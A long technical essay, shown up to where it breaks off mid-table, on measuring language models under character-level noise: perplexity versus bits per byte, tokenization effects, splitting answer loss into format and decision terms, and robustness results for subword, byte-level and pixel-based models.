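Two models can assign the same probability to a text and still have very different perplexities. Suppose a text has 20 words and 100 letters (ignoring spaces), and both models give it a probability of 2⁻¹⁶⁰, so the total loss L is 160 bits for each. The first model's tokenizer cuts the text into 20 tokens and the second's into 32:

| Measure | Formula | First model | Second model |
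|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per token | L / tokens | 8 | 5 |
| Perplexity per token | 2^(L / tokens) | 256 | 32 |
| Bits per byte (BPB) | L / bytes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Bits per character | L / characters | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Perplexity per word | 2^(L / words) | 256 | 256 |

The second model looks eight times better by perplexity per token, although it predicts the text no better than the first. The two models score the same in the last three rows because the numbers of bytes, characters and words don't depend on the tokenizer.

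To convert a published token perplexity into BPB, a reader needs the number of tokens and bytes in the test text:

BPB = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

*From Characters to Tokens* (Dolga, Maystre and colleagues, 2025) used this conversion to compare a subword model with one that predicts single characters. Both scored 1.16 BPB. The subword tokens averaged 4.12 characters, so if nearly every character is one byte, perplexity was about 27 per token for the subword model and about 2.2 per character for the other.

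In plain English text almost every character is one byte, but a Cyrillic letter takes two, so Russian text has about half as many bits per byte as per character. Perplexity per word only works for languages that put spaces between words. All of these measures also require the tokens to encode the whole text, which they don't if the tokenizer produces unknown tokens or drops characters.

### What noise does to the denominator

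Look-alike characters often take more bytes than the letters they replace. If noise replaces 20 of the 100 letters with two-byte look-alikes, the text grows to 120 bytes. The table continues the example with invented totals:

| Letters replaced | Total loss | Bytes in noisy text | Bits per noisy byte | Bits per clean byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 bits | 100 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 260 bits | 120 | 2.17 | 2.60 |
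| 50 | 300 bits | 150 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

With 20 letters replaced, dividing the total loss by the noisy text's length in bytes makes the rise in loss look more than 40% smaller. Between 20 and 50 replacements, the loss per noisy byte falls while the total loss keeps growing. GPT-2's perplexity can similarly fall under heavy noise because the loss is averaged over more tokens.

If the original letters take one byte each, noise at a realised ratio r with k-byte replacements multiplies the text's length in bytes by 1 + r(k − 1). The size of the distortion depends on the dictionary, and letter-to-digit noise causes none because digits also take one byte. In the accented sample dictionary, ṕ takes three bytes and the other four replacements take two. However, ê takes three if the file stores it as an e followed by a separate accent, so two files that look identical on screen can give different scores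 per noisy byte.

It is better to divide the total loss by the clean text's length at every noise ratio and call the result bits per clean byte. The denominator is then the same for every model and dictionary, so the curve changes only when the total loss does. The curve is also easy to compare with the entropy of the noise. If each letter has one possible replacement and p = 0.2, the noise adds about 0.72 bits per letter to an ideal model's loss, compared with a rise of 1.00 in the table.

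The rate at which the model would compress the noisy file is the total bits divided by the noisy length, so it differs from bits per clean byte. It is a poor measure of robustness because replacing characters with ones that take more bytes can lower it. Bits per character avoids this problem for one-for-one replacements, but not for scanning errors such as m → rn, which change the number of characters. When the scored target is clean, its length never changes, so there is no choice to make between clean and noisy length.

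### One text, many tokenizations

The total loss is slightly too high for most models, because the usual calculation counts only one way of splitting the text into tokens. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the string "cab" and a vocabulary of a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. A model can produce this string as cab, ca + b, c + ab or c + a + b, and the string's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all four. The tokenizer always outputs the same one, the canonical tokenization, and a standard script scores only that. If the canonical tokenization has a probability of 0.01 and the other three add up to 0.0002, the script overstates the loss by about 0.03 bits.

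The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025), so researchers have to estimate the sum over them from a sample. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (Cao and Rimell, 2021) argues that evaluations should use this sum because a score from a single tokenization reflects the tokenizer's weaknesses as well as the model's. For an English model trained on news, using the sum hardly changed the perplexity per word on other news text (22.62 to 22.56). On abstracts of scientific papers, it lowered the perplexity from 179.20 to 175.87, a reduction of 1.9%, or only about 0.4% when measured in bits.

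Chirkova and colleagues measured the gap in bits per character for GPT-2 and BLOOM. It was usually below 0.5%, but larger on unusual text:

| Text | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-2 | 0.30% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% |
| Twitter posts | BLOOM | 1.32% |
| Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.56% |
| Transcribed speeches | BLOOM | 0.23% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.99% |

For 90% of words on Wikipedia, the canonical tokenization received more than 99.9% of the probability. It received less than half for only 0.7% of words, mostly long, rare ones such as "temnospondyls".

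These estimates may be too low. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) checked a common sampling method against a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of the non-canonical tokenizations. The estimate fell below the bound in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and task. Chirkova and colleagues used a different sampler and checked it on short sentences, so it's unclear how far this criticism applies to their work.

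The missing probability can also be treated as a model error, since the training data never contains the other tokenizations. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reassigned that probability to the canonical tokenizations, which lowered the loss of GPT-2 and Llama models by about 1% or less. The exact version of this correction subtracts the same number of bits from every text, so it cancels out when a tester subtracts a model's clean total from its noisy total.

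None of these studies measured deliberately corrupted text. The error from counting one tokenization is probably larger there, because corrupted words resemble the rare words for which the canonical tokenization has the smallest share of the probability. But a 5% error would change a total of 260 bits by only 13 bits, far too little to explain large differences between models. The error puts a subword model at a slight disadvantage against a byte-level model, which has only one way to spell a text.

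For task accuracy, the usual method of scoring the canonical tokenization seems fine. Pohl and colleagues also chose answers by the probability of the non-canonical tokenizations alone. Even with their better estimator, Google's Gemma 3 27B got 81.1% of a set of science questions right, compared with 93.4% using the canonical tokenization. The canonical tokenization also did better in most other cases.

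Cao and Rimell report a side result that may matter more for LAMBADA. A model predicts the second occurrence of a word in a document much better when it is tokenized the same way as the first. In most LAMBADA passages the answer appears earlier in the text, and noise in that earlier occurrence changes its tokenization. Part of the loss on the clean last word may therefore come from the changed tokens rather than from difficulty recognising the letters.

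### Untrained models do not tie

BPB removes the token count from the denominator, but the tokenizer still affects the total loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo demonstrate this with untrained models, which guess almost uniformly among the V tokens of their vocabulary, so

BPB = tokens per byte × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which lowers the first factor, but it raises the second. On English web text, the two do not cancel:

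| Vocabulary | Tokens per byte | Bits per token | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 8 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 0.222 | 14.56 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.197 | 20 | 3.93 |

None of these models has been trained, yet the one with about 24,000 tokens has the lowest BPB. The vocabulary size that gives the minimum depends on the text. It is 504 tokens for Hindi, 8,271 for program code and 117,360 for Russian. For Chinese, Schaeffer and Koyejo found no minimum up to about a million tokens. BPB also depends on how the vocabulary is built. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, one of which allows tokens to span several words, differ by 0.88 BPB on the same English text before any training.

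Because the vocabulary has tokens for common strings, even guessing uniformly among tokens makes ordinary English more probable than random letters.

Schaeffer and Koyejo tested only clean text, but their formula also shows what noise would do to this head start. Take the 100 letters again, with an untrained subword model (V = 24,114) and an untrained byte-level model (V = 256). On clean text, the subword model needs about 22 tokens and 320 bits, and the byte-level model needs 800 bits. Now replace 20 letters with two-byte look-alikes, and suppose this raises the subword model's token count to 70:

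| | Clean | Noisy | Rise per clean byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword, untrained | 320 bits | 1,019 bits | 7.0 bits |
| Byte-level, untrained | 800 bits | 960 bits | 1.6 bits |

As noise increases, the byte-level model's loss starts much higher than the other model's but rises much less and ends slightly lower, although neither model has been trained. Perplexity per token stays at 256 for the byte-level model and 24,114 for the other throughout. So measuring the rise from clean text doesn't remove the tokenizer's influence. The effect will have a different size in trained models, and a tester can't simply subtract the untrained figures, because training changes how much each extra token adds to the loss.

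### Weak correlations with task scores

A lower BPB also doesn't reliably mean better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo used the models released with *TokEval*, which trained one 24-layer network on the same documents with 85 tokenizers. They measured each model's BPB on the text of each of four benchmarks, including the correct answers, and compared it with the model's score on that benchmark. If BPB predicted scores well, the two would have a strong negative correlation.

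| Benchmark | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Write short programs | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | −0.30 |

For BLiMP and MBPP, the 95% confidence intervals include zero. Even on GSM8K, BPB accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in scores. The scores vary between training runs, which limits how strong any correlation could be, but Schaeffer and Koyejo estimate that all four are less than half that limit.

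This finding is about models that differ mainly in their tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo also cite work in which bits per character tracked benchmark scores across released models, which varied in size and training data as well. Large differences in loss usually reflect differences in ability, but small differences in loss between models with different tokenizers may not.

BPB and accuracy could still be related as noise increases, despite this result. Within one model, both normally get worse, which alone can produce a strong correlation along a single noise curve. It is more useful to check whether the models whose loss rises most at a given noise ratio also lose the most accuracy. That requires a noise test on many models, which Schaeffer and Koyejo did not run.

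### Format, decision and rendering

To explain the weak correlations, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct answer into three parts. Let F be the event that the model's response is one of the available options. Then

−log₂ P(answer) = −log₂ P(F) − log₂ P(right option | F) − log₂ P(exact wording | right option)

A model's log loss on a reference answer, measured in bits, can be split into format, decision and rendering terms. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/16 to responding with any of the options, which makes the format term 4 bits. When it does respond with an option, it chooses the right one half the time, so the decision term is 1 bit. It words that choice exactly like the reference answer a quarter of the time, so the rendering term is 2 bits. The total is 7 bits, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on the probabilities used to calculate the decision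 term.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens needs around 135 bits for an average correct answer, 95.5 of them in the format term. Enlarging the vocabulary to about a million tokens adds 27.8 bits, 20.0 of them in the format term, but accuracy stays at chance.

Schaeffer and Koyejo tested 49 trained models from *TokSuite* and *TokEval* on four multiple-choice benchmarks, scoring either the option's letter or its full text. Each option was a single string, so the rendering term was zero. In all 16 combinations of model collection, benchmark and scoring method, a one-bit difference in bits per byte between tokenizers corresponded to a difference of less than half a bit in the decision term, and the format term accounted for the rest.

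The decision term also correlated more strongly with accuracy than the total loss on the answer did on some benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the rank correlation across 24 tokenizers was −0.89 for the decision term and −0.37 for the total loss. On HellaSwag, the figures were −0.94 and −0.81. On MMLU, the decision term had no advantage (−0.43 and −0.47).

### No metric has all three desired properties

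It would be convenient to have a metric that avoids these problems. Schaeffer and Koyejo list three properties it should have:

1. For a given tokenizer, only a model that matches the true distribution of texts gets the best expected score.
2. Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, even if their tokenizers differ.
3. Untrained models tie, whatever their tokenizers.

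They prove that no metric can have all three properties if two untrained models make different predictions. Suppose that texts follow the first untrained model's distribution. A model with the first tokenizer could make exactly the same predictions as the second untrained model. By property 1, this model must score worse than the first untrained model, and by property 2, it must score the same as the second. The two untrained models therefore can't tie, which contradicts property 3.

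BPB has the first two properties. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score from its BPB gives a metric with the first and third, but two models with identical predictions can then get different scores. The proof applies to any model that assigns probabilities to tokens, but it assumes that the tokenizers lose no information, so it doesn't cover tokenizers with unknown tokens.

Another metric intended to be fair subtracts the loss of a simple model, based only on token frequencies, from the loss of the model being tested. Its supporters cited its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came from mixing models of different sizes, since larger models do better on both measures. It fell to 0.057 once they removed the differences between sizes.

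### The case for bits per byte

BPB is still a reasonable measure for people who want a score that depends on the probability of the text and not on how the tokenizer splits it. They can also question whether untrained models should get equal scores, since the tokenizer is part of the system and one that encodes ordinary text more compactly does save bits. Schaeffer and Koyejo agree that BPB correctly measures how many bits a model and its tokenizer need to encode a text.

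In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use BPB to compare byte-level and subword models of different sizes. They argue that reversible tokenization preserves the total entropy of the text. This is true of the source of the text, but a model's loss also includes the model's own errors, which can depend on the tokenizer. Their results show the kind of disagreement Schaeffer and Koyejo describe. Running a subword model's layers four times closed most of its BPB gap with the ordinary byte-level models, and it then scored higher than they did on question answering.

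Tomasz Limisiewicz, who has used BPB to study tokenizers, replied that BPB is a good but imperfect early signal when it is measured on held-out text from the training mixture, not on benchmark text. *TokEval*'s data partly supports him. On the held-out mixture, BPB had a rank correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores. But BPB on multilingual text had a correlation of +0.36 with MBPP scores, so tokenizers that had worse BPB on that text tended to do better at programming.

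Schaeffer and Koyejo object that such correlations compare the loss on one kind of text with the score on another. That is a fair objection to treating BPB as a measure of maths ability, but it matters less to someone who only wants to predict GSM8K scores early. A correlation of −0.65 is useful for that, though they would still need to check the prediction for each task and choice of text.

### How noise can separate loss from accuracy

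The same split applies to a noise test in which the question is corrupted and the answer options stay clean. Here are invented probabilities for one question with four options:

| | Right option | Best wrong option | Other two together | Format | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 3.64 bits | 1.00 bits | 4.64 bits |
| Noisy, case A | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 7.64 bits | 1.00 bits | 8.64 bits |
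| Noisy, case B | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 3.06 bits | 1.26 bits | 4.32 bits |

In case A, the noise makes every option 16 times less likely, perhaps because the model now gives more probability to garbled text. The loss on the right answer rises by 4 bits, but the right answer is still the most likely option. In case B, the loss on the right answer falls, but the model chooses a wrong option because the noise has raised that option's probability more. A tester who looked only at the loss would misjudge the effect on accuracy in both cases.

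The decision term sets limits on accuracy. If it is below 1 bit, the right option has more than half of the probability given to all options, so the model chooses it. With k options, a decision term above log₂ k means that the right option has less than an equal share, so another option has a higher probability and the answer is wrong. On a two-class task such as SST-2, both limits are 1 bit, so the answer is right exactly when the decision term is below 1 bit. A fine-tuned classifier gives probabilities only to the classes, so its format term is zero and its loss equals the decision term. The perplexity of the review itself measures how predictable the review's spelling and wording are, and does not include the loss from choosing a label.

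When a model writes its own answer, the spelling it uses can affect its scores. After reading a passage full of Cyrillic look-alikes, a model might give "camera" a total probability of 0.6 but split it equally between the clean spelling and one with a Cyrillic а. The loss on the clean spelling is then one bit higher than if it had received the full 0.6, although the model has identified the word just as well. Whether accuracy falls depends on whether the marking accepts the Cyrillic spelling.

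The split also holds for noisy text, but it is unknown how much of the added loss falls into each term. Results for tokenizers are a weak guide, because changing the tokenizer leaves the question intact, while noise can destroy the word that distinguishes the right option from the others. Noise may therefore change the decision term much more than a new tokenizer does, especially at high noise ratios or on short texts.

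A tester can separate the format and decision terms without extra model runs by saving the probability of every option at each noise ratio. The format term is minus the logarithm of the options' summed probability, and the decision term is the right option's negative log probability minus the format term. The prompt style has to stay the same at every noise ratio, because changing it can affect accuracy more than moderate noise does. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on the harder ARC science questions with two common prompt styles. It scored 50.1% when it had to complete the question with the answer's text, and 72.4% with an MMLU-style prompt. Falcon-7B's score fell from 40.2% to 25.9% with the same change.

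## Results for subword, byte-level and pixel-based models

Noise tests from 2025 and 2026 cover dozens of subword models, a few byte-level ones and very few that read text as images. Most compare models that differ in size, training data and input format at once, so there is rarely a single explanation when one model degrades more slowly than another as noise increases.

### Typos in twelve languages

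Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, counted per word. The models come from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, and OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text. Each prompt included three solved examples before the question.

The instruction-tuned Qwen models scored almost the same on XNLI with 10% typos as without any. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, 10% typos lowered their average from just over 50 to around 45. On MGSM, a multilingual set of school maths problems, their average fell from about 40 to about 27 with 70% typos. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning tasks are more sensitive to typos than classification.

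That conclusion depends on how chance level is treated. They also published exact scores for Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. Here is what the model kept between 10% and 70% typos:

| Task | Chance | Score at 10% | Score at 70% | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 33.3 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 77% | 44% |
| Belebele | 25 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 81% | 71% |
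| MMMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 72% | 34% |
| MGSM | 0 | 53.8 | 38.8 | 72% | 72% |

MGSM looks like one of the two most fragile tasks in the fifth column and the most robust in the sixth. A model can't guess the answer to a maths problem, so noise could wipe out its whole MGSM score, whereas guessing alone would get a third of XNLI's answers right. These results cover only one model, and the comparison starts at 10% noise rather than at zero, but I would not call XNLI robust on this evidence.

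The same experiment compared three sources of typos at equal rates: MulTypo, which follows each language's keyboard layout; the WikiTypo dictionary; and a simple baseline that makes the same kinds of edit as MulTypo but ignores keyboard layout. At a 70% typo rate, Gemma's XNLI scores were close together (43.2, 38.8 and 40.7), but its MGSM scores were 38.8, 16.4 and 12.0. Gemma may have scored higher on MGSM with MulTypo because MulTypo never changes numbers. If the other two sources do, some of the maths problems will have a different correct answer.

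In the Gemma family, larger models lost a smaller share of their scores. At 10% typos, the relative drop was 9.9% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 5.7% for the 4-billion one and 3.7% for the 12-billion one. In points, though, the three models lost roughly the same amount, about 2.4, 2.9 and 2.3, and the larger models started from higher scores. In the Qwen family, the relative drop shows no trend, at 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%.

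Zhao and colleagues also describe English as consistently the most robust language. This fits the results for Gemma, whose English score rose slightly with 10% typos, but not those for Qwen, which lost 5.6% in English and less in French (3.3%), German (4.0%) and Russian (4.7%). Qwen lost the most in Bengali (17.5%). Not every dataset covers every language, so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

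Raising the number of solved examples from zero to five barely changed the gap between clean and noisy scores. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised clean scores but didn't reduce the losses from noise. Gemma's tuned models still fell from about 48 to 33 on MGSM at 40% typos.

### Forty-one models on one noisy task

A model's accuracy can drop only slightly under noise because it was already low on clean text. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) compared 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their noise test used 500 voice-assistant requests from the MASSIVE dataset, and the model had to choose the purpose of each request from a list of 60. They inserted, deleted and replaced random characters using one random seed, and did not report the typo rate.

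The last column below subtracts the published drop from the published clean accuracy:

| Model | Clean | Drop in points | With typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean accuracy of all 41 models, but it lost nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ganesh and colleagues therefore recommend Qwen2.5 for users who make typos. But the two models' scores with typos differ by only five requests, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 2.2 points. Users who expect both clean and misspelled requests would do better with Qwen2, since it is more accurate on the clean ones and not measurably worse on the misspelled ones.

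The two Qwen models use the same tokenizer, so the input format can't explain why their scores dropped by different amounts. Qwen2.5's clean score may be unusually low, since the version without instruction tuning scored 69.4% on the same requests, seven points higher. The scoring accepts only an exact label, so some of the tuned model's errors may have been unrelated to understanding the request, and typos could not lower its score on those requests any further.

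Ganesh and colleagues also converted the requests to lower case and report a drop of exactly 0.0 points for each of the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text. They interpret this as robustness, but a drop of exactly zero in all 28 models more likely means that the requests were already in lower case. Logging the realised ratio would have shown whether the conversion changed any text.

### Shuffled letters and invisible characters

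Much heavier noise separates models that look alike on clean text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, the retitled 2026 version of their study of single-character tokens, corrupted the English maths problems of GSM8K in three ways:

- **Typos:** each selected word gets four edits in a row: a deletion, a substitution, a swap of neighbouring letters and an insertion. The substitutions come from a fixed table that mixes look-alikes with keyboard neighbours, such as a → @, 4, q, s or z.
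- **Shuffling:** the letters of each selected word go into random order.
- **Invisible characters:** one, two or three characters that display as nothing follow every visible character.

The typos and shuffling affect 30% to 100% of all words with at least three letters. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% | Typos, 100% | Shuffled, 30% | Shuffled, 100% | One invisible | Three invisible |
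|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 62.0 | 5.5 | 83.0 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 0.7 |

The clean scores lie within 2.6 points of each other, so they can't account for the spread under noise. A model's score under one kind of noise also doesn't predict its score under another. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B are tied at 30% typos, but Qwen scores 53.6% and Llama 10.0% when an invisible character is inserted after each visible one.

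Typos did far more harm than shuffling letters at the same ratio, probably because shuffling keeps every letter while deletion and substitution remove some. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 90% of the GSM8K problems with the letters of every eligible word shuffled, although a person could barely read them. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the model may have recognised some problems from its training data.

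Zhuo and colleagues got their most useful result for testers by replacing the invisible characters with a capital A. Inserting one A after every character cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2%, much lower than with two. The tokenizer often merged a single A with the letter next to it, so the letter disappeared into an unrelated token. When the researchers forced every character to be its own token, fewer insertions again did less harm. Because only the tokenization of the noisy text differed, this is unusually direct evidence that tokenization caused the failure.

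Splitting words into unfamiliar tokens does little harm to a large model by itself. Zhuo and colleagues split every word of the clean problems at a random point and tokenized the two parts separately. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.5% for Qwen3-30B and from 93.6% to 93.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Models do worse when letters are missing or share a token with noise.

The variety of inserted characters also affects accuracy. Qwen3-30B got 67.1% of the problems right when the program always inserted the same invisible character, but about 2% when the program drew from all 256 available ones. A noise dictionary with one replacement per letter may therefore be much easier for a current model than one with twenty, even at the same ratio.

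The prompt also affects the score. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B scored 43.4% when the prompt did not mention the noise, 66.0% when it asked the model to remove meaningless characters first, and 78.8% when it included a worked example of doing so. If models are tested with different prompts, differences in their scores could easily come from the prompts rather than the models.

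### Recent frontier models

For stronger models, *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) gives GSM8K results from April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and for DeepSeek-V3.2, alongside two small models. The problems were rewritten in English that imitates non-native speakers, and then received typos. With German-style English, the accuracies were:

| Model | No typos | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Share kept at 0.7 |
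|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 80.7% | 77.2% | 73.6% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 78.6% | 75.1% | 70.6% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.9% | 67.4% | 60.2% | 51.3% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.5% | 59.1% | 52.0% | 43.7% | 72% |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost less than the small models by any measure, and a typo rate of 0.1 hardly affected them. But the style of English mattered as much as heavy typos did. Without any typos, GPT-5.2 scored 81.5% on German-style problems and 72.6% on Spanish-style ones. Both scores are low for school maths, given that DeepSeek's older V3.1 model scored 96.3% on the original problems in Zhuo and colleagues' test. Rewriting the problems in these styles may have made some of them ambiguous or unanswerable, in which case a more robust model would not have done better on them.

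The two studies also show that a noise percentage means little by itself. At "70%", V3.1 kept 37% of its clean accuracy in Zhuo and colleagues' typo test (96.3% to 35.9%), while V3.2 kept 88% in the other study. The models are different versions, but a more obvious cause of the gap is that Zhuo and colleagues made four edits in every selected word.

### Fourteen tokenizers in otherwise identical models

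None of these comparisons isolates the input format. Altıntaş and colleagues come much closer, because their 14 one-billion-parameter models share an architecture, a mixture of training data and, where their vocabularies overlap, even their starting weights. The noise is a fixed set of hand-made variants of each question rather than a dictionary applied at rising ratios. This table gives the relative drop in accuracy for five of the tokenizers, where 0.10 means a loss of 10%:

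| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Non-English noise | Unicode styling | Average of all 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Aya | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

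"Noise" here includes typos, look-alike characters, scanning errors and misplaced spaces. "Styling" means letters in special Unicode forms, such as letters inside circles. XGLM's tokenizer handles styled letters well because it applies NFKC normalisation first, so the model mostly receives plain letters. The drawback is that the tokenizer can't represent the styled characters at all.

TokenMonster has the best average despite a vocabulary of 32,000 entries built from English alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect its consistency is the reason. For example, many tokenizers have different tokens for "hello" with and without a preceding space, while TokenMonster treats the two alike. But character noise contributes little to its lead. Most of its advantage over ByT5 comes from scientific notation, accent marks and non-English word forms. TokenMonster's model also had lower clean accuracy, which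 makes its relative drop look smaller.

Bytes were the best input for ordinary English misspellings, but TokenMonster, XGLM and a tokenizer called Comma all did better on English noise. So even with the same architecture, switching to bytes does not protect a model against every kind of character noise.

Altıntaş and colleagues could not keep the amount of text equal across models because they trained each one on 100 billion tokens. A ByT5 token is a single byte, so that model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, while the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer trained on 471. They retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount affected clean accuracy but did not explain the differences in robustness.

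They conclude that the tokenizer matters more than the model's size, but I am less sure given their results. The average drops for the 13 tokenizers other than TokenMonster lie between 0.22 and 0.27. Training the Llama 3.2 version at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters gave average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, so the largest model's improvement was nearly as big as the range among those 13 tokenizers. Noise was also the only category in which size made a clear difference.

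### Byte-level models that learn their own groups

ByT5's tokenizer passes every byte to the model separately, which makes sequences long and training expensive. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, avoid this with H-Net, which learns to bundle bytes into groups:

1. A small encoder turns each byte into a vector that also reflects the bytes before it.
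2. A router compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes and starts a new group where they differ enough.
3. A large main network processes one vector per group.
4. A small decoder turns the result back into predictions for individual bytes.

The router's score for a boundary before byte t is

p_t = ½ × (1 − cos(q_t, k_{t−1}))

where q_t and k_{t−1} are learned transformations of the vectors for byte t and the byte before it, and cos is their cosine similarity. (This p has nothing to do with the noise ratio.) A new group starts if the score is at least 0.5, meaning that the similarity is zero or negative. If the similarity is 0.6, the score is 0.2 and the byte stays in the current group. If it is −0.2, the score is 0.6 and a new group begins.

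On English text the groups average 4.5 to 5 bytes, about the length of a subword token. But a tokenizer matches text exactly against its vocabulary, while the router uses vectors that can change gradually. The router may therefore group "doctör" the same way as "doctor", with only the bytes of ö different. This could explain the robustness, but confirming it would require comparing the groups in clean and noisy text.

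Hwang and colleagues report that H-Net, whose training mixture contained no noise, was far more robust than a token-based Transformer on noisy versions of HellaSwag. The test originated with the Byte Latent Transformer, a 2024 model that groups bytes according to how hard the next one is to predict. It uses five kinds of noise: all capitals, random capitals, dropped letters, repeated letters, and capitals with a space after every letter. Each kind has a fixed setting, so the result is an average over the five rather than a curve of performance against noise level.

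H-Net's advantage over the Transformer under noise is fairly good evidence for byte input because the two models had the same amount of training data and compute. At sizes above a billion parameters, an H-Net with one level of grouping also matched the Transformer's perplexity and task scores on clean text. However, the architectures differ because H-Net's encoder and decoder use Mamba-2 layers, which process a sequence step by step with a running memory. Versions with two levels of grouping also outperformed the Transformer on clean text, so some of their advantage under noise may come from being better models.

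### Converting a subword model to bytes

Training a byte-level model from scratch is expensive, so Bao and colleagues convert existing subword models into H-Nets, using about 125 billion bytes of text. In an intermediate stage the model reads bytes but still predicts the original tokens. Afterwards it both reads and writes bytes. The conversion costs some clean accuracy:

| Model and task | Original | Reads bytes, predicts tokens | Reads and writes bytes |
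|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HellaSwag | 73.7% | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 56.0% | 51.6% | 51.8% |
| Qwen-3 4B, HellaSwag | 73.6% | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B, MMLU | 73.0% | 66.8% | 68.5% |

A converted model must therefore degrade less under noise than the original to match its score on noisy text. The Llama variant penalised for ending its groups before spaces stayed about ten points below the original on noisy HellaSwag.

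Byte input might help less here than in a model trained from scratch because of the conversion method. Bao and colleagues train the router to reproduce the original tokenizer's boundaries and the main network to reproduce the original model's predictions. The new model receives every letter, but it has learned to group letters as the subword model did on its training text, so it may inherit some of the subword model's difficulty with unfamiliar spellings. Comparing a converted H-Net with one trained from scratch, at equal clean accuracy, would test this.

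### Text as pixels

The evidence for pixel input comes mostly from small models such as PIXEL and MIXAR, which kept more of their clean accuracy under noise than most of the text models tested alongside them. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tests DeepSeek-OCR, a more recent system that compresses images of text into a small number of visual tokens and transcribes them. Before rendering the page, it swapped two letters or shuffled all the letters in 5% or 10% of the words.

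With swaps in 10% of words, transcription precision fell from 88.0% to 78.1% in the model's Tiny mode, which uses the fewest visual tokens. In the most accurate of the three modes tested, it fell only from 97.9% to 93.8%. Shuffling gave similar results. On pages of random letters, precision in Tiny mode was 19.8%.

These drops mean something different from a drop on SST-2 or GSM8K. A faithful transcription keeps the misspelling, so a model that corrects "porblem" to "problem" makes an error here, although the same correction would help it answer a question. If precision counts whole words, correcting only the swapped words, and all of them, would lower it by about ten points, which is close to the drop in Tiny mode. The collapse on random letters also suggests that the model uses its knowledge of English to fill in unclear text. A model with pixel input doesn't necessarily read letter by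 letter, and at low resolution it may mostly guess words.

### Which differences come from the input format

The studies differ in what they hold equal, and only some use a replacement dictionary:

| Study | Noise levels | Replacement dictionary | Held equal between models |
|---|---|---|---|
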